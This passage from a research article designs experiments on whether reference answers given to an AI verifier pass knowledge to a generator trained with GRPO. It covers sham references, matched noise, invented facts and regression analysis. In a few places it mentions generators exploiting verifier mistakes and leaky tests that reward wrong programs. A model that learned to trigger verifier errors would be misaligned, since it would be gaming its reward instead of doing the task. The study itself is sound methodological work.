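Goel and colleagues studied training, but with labels instead of scores. They fine-tuned 7- to 9-billion-parameter students on the answers of smaller supervisor models specialised in each task, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. Students gained more when their mistakes differed from their supervisors'. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the accuracy gap between student and supervisor.

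Goel and colleagues then looked at questions that the supervisor got right but that the student got wrong even after training on the true answers. Students trained on the supervisor's labels got 42.2% of these right. Goel and colleagues see this as knowledge passing from supervisor to student. Some knowledge probably did pass, but two training runs of the same model also give different answers to some questions by chance, so the 42.2% overstates the transfer. Students trained on labels also see the supervisor's answer directly, which they would not if they were given only a score.

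Shared errors can distort a comparison between verifiers with and without references. In the example with two equally knowledgeable judges, a reference that each used perfectly would raise $J$ by 0.5 for the related judge and by only 0.3 for the unrelated one. The reference would seem to add more knowledge to the related judge, but the larger gain would only reflect more shared mistakes being exposed. The mathematics results of Aggarwal and colleagues are noisy but fit this pattern, since references raised the average score when Qwen3-1.7B judged its own family but not when it judged OctoThinker, which derives from Llama.

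Using the same verifier at every dose keeps its model family constant, but giving it references will still reduce the effect of errors it shares with the generator. An experimenter can measure that effect by collecting answers known to be wrong and comparing how often the verifier accepts those from the generator with how often it accepts those from other models. *Verification Mirage* (2026) uses a similar test for models that answer questions about medical images. It hides which model wrote each answer and adjusts for how lenient each verifier is and how convincing each generator's mistakes are.

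## A design that changes knowledge and holds the rest fixed

Most of the confounds described so far arise because researchers compare different verifiers. An experiment can avoid many of them by using the same frozen model as the verifier in every run and changing only a short passage of notes in its prompt. The instructions, prompt length and yes/no output stay the same, and the notes contain the correct answer in only some runs. Published studies have used most parts of this design, but nobody appears to have combined them.

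Suppose the task is to answer factual questions in a few words without looking anything up. The experimenter picks questions that the verifier mostly gets wrong on its own, because a reference adds little when the verifier already knows the answer. Before training, the generator answers each question 256 times so the experimenter can see which questions it sometimes gets right and which it almost never does. The generator then trains with GRPO for 20 passes, sampling eight answers per question on each pass, or 160 per question in total.

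The experiment has seven arms, each with its own freshly trained generators:

| Arm | Notes in the verifier's prompt | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| No reference | Neutral filler | Aggarwal and colleagues, in mathematics |
| Sham | The reference to a different question | Krumdick and colleagues, for judging but not training |
| 25%, 50% and 75% (three arms) | The correct answer for a random share of questions, shams for the rest | Wang and colleagues, with majority votes for the rest |
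| 100% | The correct answer to every question | Common practice |
| Matched noise | The correct answer to every question, but a program flips some verdicts | Random flips in several studies, though not matched to an uninformed verifier |

The gap between the untrained generator and the no-reference arm shows how much training achieves when the verifier has only its own knowledge, including any gain that random rewards would also have produced. Any difference between the no-reference and sham arms comes from the presence of reference-like text. The gap between the sham and 100% arms is the effect of correct information. It includes side effects, such as fewer verifier mistakes for the generator to exploit, but not the effects of a different model or a longer prompt.

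### Making a sham reference

A sham has to look like a real reference and reveal nothing about the answer, which is hard to do. Suppose the question is when Britain and the United States signed the Treaty of Paris. A note that Benjamin Franklin signed it leaves out the date but still narrows it to his lifetime. A note with the wrong date is a false reference and might make the verifier reject correct answers.

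The simplest solution is to shuffle the answer key, so that each question gets the full reference answer to a different question, such as "Diplomats signed the Peace of Westphalia in October 1648". Shuffled references have the same length, vocabulary and style as the real ones, and they name their own subject, so the verifier can tell that they are about something else. The instructions should be identical in every arm and tell the verifier to use the reference if it answers the question and otherwise to rely on its own knowledge. Without this instruction, the verifier might reject every answer that doesn't match the shuffled reference, and GRPO would have nothing to learn from.

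Before training, the experimenter checks on a set of saved answers that the verifier has the same false-positive and false-negative rates with the sham as with the filler. Comparing only the Youden index $J$ could miss a change in these rates. If the sham made the verifier stricter, lowering false positives and raising false negatives by 10 points each, $J$ would stay the same, but the generator could learn at a different speed. In tests by Krumdick and colleagues, unrelated references barely changed the judges' agreement with experts, so a neutral sham seems achievable.

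### Spillover between questions

In the 25%, 50% and 75% arms, the experimenter chooses the covered questions at random within groups of similar base coverage. Rotating the covered questions across runs makes the comparison more precise because each question serves as its own control. With four runs at 25%, for example, each question can have its real reference in one run and a sham in the other three.

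However, the questions in one run are not independent, because they all update the same generator. Good verdicts on covered questions may train the generator to search its memory better or to write answers in the expected form, which also helps with uncovered questions. Bad verdicts on uncovered questions can also make the generator worse at covered ones, as the collapse under majority voting showed.

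Suppose, using invented numbers, that generators gain 4 points on average in the sham arm, while in the 50% arm they gain 16 points on covered questions and 9 on uncovered ones. The covered questions gained 12 points more than they would have in the sham arm. Five of those points are spillover, which the uncovered questions also received, and the other 7 are the difference between covered and uncovered questions within the 50% arm. An experimenter who mixed doses within a single run and had no separate sham arm would miss the spillover.

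Learning one treaty's date doesn't help with another's, so spillover mostly reflects better recall or better-formatted answers. The 7-point difference is specific to the covered questions and could come from better picking or new facts.

### Matching the verifier's error rates

A more accurate verifier tends to train a better generator, whatever makes it accurate. In the matched-noise arm, the verifier has every correct answer, but a program flips some of its verdicts until $J$ is as low as in the no-reference arm. Flipping each verdict with probability $f$ multiplies $J$ by $1-2f$, so lowering $J$ from 0.90 to 0.45 takes $f = 0.25$.

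Matching $J$ alone isn't enough. Suppose the verifier without references accepts 45% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, while the verifier with references makes each mistake 5% of the time. Flipping a quarter of all verdicts gives the right $J$ but raises both error rates to 27.5%. To match them separately, the program flips acceptances with probability $a$ and rejections with probability $b$. The new rates are

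$$\rho^{+}_{\text{new}} = \rho^{+}(1-a) + (1-\rho^{+})\,b, \qquad \rho^{-}_{\text{new}} = \rho^{-}(1-b) + (1-\rho^{-})\,a$$

Solving for 45% and 10% gives $a = 0.075$ and $b = 0.425$. The program has to flip verdicts, because if it only shrank the rewards, GRPO's scaling would undo the change.

The two arms now have the same error rates overall, but their errors fall on different questions. Suppose a verifier knows 45% of the answers and accepts 82% of whatever it reads on the remaining questions. If the share of correct answers is the same on both sets of questions, this verifier would have the no-reference rates above. Its $J$ is 1 on the questions it knows and 0 on the others, while in the matched-noise arm $J$ is 0.45 on every question. If the generator learns from the answer key, the matched-noise arm should do better on the questions the verifier doesn't know, and do worse or learn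 more slowly on the ones it knows. An average over all questions could hide both differences.

The experimenter could also match the error rates within each group of questions. On questions the verifier doesn't know, the flipped verdicts would then contain no information about the answer either. Any remaining difference between the arms would come from something other than average accuracy, such as errors that the generator can learn to trigger.

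Error rates drift as the generator improves, so the program has to update $a$ and $b$ during training. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* describes a way to track false negatives by sending only a random sample of rejected answers to a second checker. Suppose the verifier accepts 300 answers and rejects 700. The second checker examines 70 of the rejected answers and finds that 6 are correct, which implies about 60 correct answers among all 700 and a false-negative rate of about 60/360, or 17%. This calculation assumes that all 300 accepted answers are correct, so with a lenient judge the experimenter has to sample accepted answers too.

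### What random errors cost in practice

Published noise curves show why the experiment needs its own matched-noise arm. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, reversed the rewards for whole questions when training Qwen2.5-7B. *Rate or Fate?* reports flips of individual verdicts for a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems, with five runs per setting. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* reports flips of all the test results for a question at once, for Qwen3 8B on easier Python problems, with three to six runs per setting. The table shows how much of the gain from error-free training remained:

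| Average $J$ | Lv and colleagues | *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* | *Rate or Fate?* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.7 | – | 99% | 73% |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | – | 95% | 23% to 40% |
| 0.2 | 95% | 80% | – |
| 0 | No learning | 27% | 8% |

At similar values of $J$, one setup kept nearly all of its gain and another lost more than half, so a curve from one setup can't show how much a loss of accuracy would reduce the gain in another. The generator matters too. Gupta and Joshi report that in the experiments by Lv and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions were flipped, although $J$ still averaged 0.4.

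Some of the tolerance probably comes from models learning something easier, such as how to format answers. The model that Lv and colleagues trained started at only 4.82% on MATH-500, so part of its rise to over 70% may have come from learning to present answers properly. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, answers without a proper code block kept their penalty even when the program flipped the test results. The model could therefore still learn formatting from the verifier at $J = 0$, which helps explain the 27%.

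The *Rate or Fate?* experiment also shows why studies need to match the two error rates separately. At $J = 0.3$, accuracy rose from 12.8% to 16.0% when all the errors were false negatives, but only to 14.6% when they were all false positives. The paper's theory predicts this order at the start of training. At 12.8% accuracy, the advantage gap $J/\sigma$ is about 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives. But the theory predicts faster progress late in training when all the errors are false positives, so the order could reverse in a longer run.

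How the errors cluster matters as well. At a flip rate of 10%, these were the best scores in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured as the average share of tests passed:

| What the program flipped | Best score | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 | 4 |
| All results for a question | 0.891 | 6 |
| One test's results for every answer to a question | 0.893 | 2 |
| All results for single answers | 0.864 | 2 |
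| Single test results | 0.854 | 2 |

Flipping all the results for a question exactly reverses the advantages, apart from any formatting penalty. At a 10% flip rate, 90% of groups keep the right advantages and 10% get the opposite ones, so the average update keeps its direction and 80% of its strength. When results are flipped individually at the same rate, with 16 answers per question, 81% of groups contain at least one wrong verdict. Several rows have only two runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

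The matched-noise arm should flip verdicts one at a time, because flipping them for a whole group of answers at once can't match false positives and false negatives separately. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* drew the two kinds of error independently for each group. In any group with only one kind, every answer got the same reward, so the group contributed nothing to training. Swapping the two error rates left the distribution of updates unchanged.

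Fresh random flips still don't persist the way a verifier's false beliefs do. In an extra arm, experimenters could decide once, for each distinct answer to each question, whether to flip its verdict, and keep that decision throughout training. This is practical for short factual answers because the same ones recur often.

### Invented and false facts

The strongest test uses invented facts, which the generator can't have known before training. The experimenter invents 240 treaties, randomly assigns each a signing month, and adds them to the training questions in every arm.

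A name might still suggest a month, or the generator might favour one. To rule this out, the answer in the key is May for half of the runs and October for the other half. The score for a run is the share of answers that match its own key minus the share that match the other key. If no facts pass to the generator, the score averages zero. In a made-up example where generators answer with their own key's month 46% of the time and the other key's month 5% of the time, the score is 41 points.

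The test uses reworded versions of the training questions. A harder version asks whether the parties signed a treaty in spring or autumn, which requires the generator to use the fact. The controls are treaties for which the verifier never had references.

Months suit this test because learning by elimination works only if the generator can guess the right answer. If the generator starts by guessing evenly among the 12 months, about half the groups of eight answers will contain the right one. Using seasons, months and days of the year as answers would show how quickly this learning breaks down as the number of alternatives grows.

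The experimenter can also give the verifier false answers to real questions. This is a harder test, because the generator has to override what it has already learned, and judges often ignore false references. Choosing suitable questions reduces this problem. In the main comparison by Lee and colleagues, plausible false references on PopQA lowered accuracy by less than two points for six of the seven judges and by 10.9 points for the seventh, GPT-4o. Invented facts mostly avoid the problem, since the judge has not learned a conflicting answer.

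The false answers also need to be chosen at random. If they come from the generator's own mistakes, as in Zhu and Kang's wrong key, a generator that gives them after training may only be repeating mistakes it already made before training.

A positive result would prove that yes/no verdicts can pass facts to this generator, but not that they explain its gains on real questions, where better recall may matter more. To estimate how much they explain, the experimenter can compare invented treaties with real ones on which the generator initially does no better than guessing. If it gains 40 points on the invented treaties and 45 on the real ones, elimination could account for nearly all of the real-treaty gain. If it gains only 10 on the invented treaties and 45 on the real ones, the real-treaty gain probably drew on knowledge that the generator's first 256 samples didn't reveal.

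### A preregistered comparison of two verifiers

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) is a good model for such an experiment. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 basic Python exercises. One arm used the original tests, about three per exercise, which some wrong programs pass. The other used a separate set of about 105 tests per exercise. Both arms used the same exercises, training settings and five random seeds. Before collecting any data, Zhang fixed the number of runs and decided to treat a loss of up to 1.5 points on new exercises as negligible.

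In the experiment cited earlier through Gupta and Joshi, faulty tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points. The generators trained with the larger test set finished 0.20 points ahead, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.75 points on the gap. The result met the criterion, but the 1.5-point margin was generous. Both arms improved by only 1.6 to 2.9 points over the untrained model, so a loss of 1.5 points would have erased at least half of the improvement.

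The larger test set also graded the new exercises, so the grading wasn't fully independent of the verifier in the arm that used that set. This should have favoured that arm, which makes the small gap more convincing. However, the two sets had no tests in common on 313 of the 378 exercises, so the arms differed in what the verifier knew as well as how much.

Zhang labels every result as confirmatory or exploratory. On the 47 new exercises with detectably leaky tests, the generators trained with the original tests finished 1.60 points behind. Zhang found this difference only after looking at the data and treated it as exploratory. In a second model family, the difference was 1.39 points in the opposite direction. An analysis by base coverage could also produce a difference that does not replicate, so the experimenter should fix the coverage groups and the main test in advance.

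Zhang planned to check a sample of wrongly rewarded programs by hand before starting, but the check failed because 8 of the 24 verdicts depended on quirks of the tests. A second check also failed, and Zhang then examined all 2,821 such programs. The share judged truly wrong fell from 69% to 48% as the rules for excluding faulty tests improved. An experiment that uses reference answers is likely to have similar problems with its answer key.

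Zhang also drew new samples from the untrained models. On 9 of the 11 exercises with the most persistent false positives, the untrained models' wrong programs that passed the tests showed the typical error at least as often as those written after training. So the leaky tests had mostly selected mistakes the models already made. The treaty experiment needs the same control, which means counting decoy answers in the untrained generator's samples.

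### The regression

The main analysis asks whether the effect of the dose depends on base coverage. For question $i$ in training run $r$, the model is

$$g_{ir} = \alpha + \beta_1 d_{ir} + \beta_2 b_i + \beta_3\, d_{ir} b_i + \varepsilon_{ir}$$

Here $g$ is the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, on a reworded version of the question. The delivered dose $d$ is measured against the sham arm, base coverage $b$ is a share between 0 and 1, and $\varepsilon$ is everything else that affects the gain. The effect of one unit of dose is $\beta_1 + \beta_3 b$, so $\beta_1$ is the effect on questions the generator never got right ($b = 0$).

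The table shows two possible outcomes, with invented numbers and equally many questions in each coverage group:

| Base coverage | Outcome A, dose 0 | Outcome A, dose 0.4 | Outcome A, dose 0.8 | Outcome B, dose 0 | Outcome B, dose 0.4 | Outcome B, dose 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 20% | 4 | 14 | 24 | 4 | 14 | 24 |
| 40% | 8 | 28 | 48 | 8 | 18 | 28 |
| Average | 4 | 14 | 24 | 4 | 14 | 24 |

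The two outcomes have the same average gains, and so the same dose-response curve, but their regression coefficients differ. In outcome A, $\beta_1$ is 0 and $\beta_3$ is 125, so the dose helps only on questions where the generator already had some correct answers, as it would if the verifier merely picked better. In outcome B, $\beta_1$ is 25 and $\beta_3$ is 0, so the dose helps just as much on questions the generator never got right. This suggests that the generators in outcome B gained new knowledge, and they should also score well above zero on the invented treaties.

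Questions with high base coverage have little room to improve, so a straight line in $b$ will fit badly across the whole range. It is safer to estimate each coverage group separately. The experimenter also needs two sets of samples from the untrained generator, one to measure $b$ and one for the starting accuracy in $g$. Otherwise, questions that scored zero by bad luck would seem to improve even without training.

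The experimenter randomises the assigned dose but not the delivered dose. A verifier may use references best on clearly worded questions, which the generator may also learn most easily. The experimenter can avoid this problem by comparing questions by assigned dose and dividing the difference in gain by the difference in $J$. If references raise $J$ by 0.4 and the gain by 10 points, the estimate is 25 points per unit of $J$. This method assumes that references affect the generator only by making verdicts more accurate, which is false if they also change which styles the verifier rewards.

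One unlucky training run affects all its questions together, so even thousands of questions don't make up for having too few runs. Zhang therefore treats the seed as the unit of analysis. With five pairs of runs, the smallest p-value the exact test can give is 1/32, or about 0.031, and with four pairs it is 1/16. Eight seeds would lower it to 1/256 and would also fit the rotation of covered questions.

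The experiment also needs several model families, analysed separately, because the gains from random rewards vary widely between them. Seven arms, eight seeds and three families make 168 runs. At the 64 GPU-hours per run that *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* reports for models of similar size, this would take about 10,800 GPU-hours, though short factual answers should need less compute than programs. Yue and Vance did 814 runs, which suggests that 168 is manageable.

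### Adjusting for accuracy

Adding the verifier's measured accuracy to the regression, to see whether knowledge matters beyond making the verifier more accurate, would remove the effect that the experiment is meant to measure. This is because a verifier that answers only yes or no can pass on knowledge only through which answers it accepts. In both outcome A and outcome B, the gain depends on the assigned dose only through $J$, so an analysis that also fully accounts for $J$ would show no effect of the assigned dose, whether or not the generator had learned new facts. Similarly, if a trial of a blood-pressure drug adjusted for patients' blood pressure after treatment, it could show no effect on strokes even if the drug prevented them.

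The adjustment can even make references look harmful. Suppose half the questions are about famous facts and half are about obscure ones. The verifier has a high $J$ on famous facts with or without references, but has a high $J$ on obscure facts only with them. Generators gain 20 points on famous facts with or without references. On obscure facts, they gain 10 points with references and nothing without them. References therefore raise the average gain from 10 points to 15.

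Without references, the questions on which the verifier has a high $J$ are all famous facts, and their average gain is 20 points. With references, they are a mixture of both kinds, and their average gain is 15 points. Comparing only high-$J$ questions therefore makes references appear to reduce the gain by 5 points, because the mixture is harder than the famous facts alone.

Measured accuracy is still useful for checking that the dose took effect. To isolate the effect of accuracy, the experimenter has to change it deliberately, as in the matched-noise arm. Both sides of the comparison then use the same questions, and the program randomly selects which verdicts to flip.
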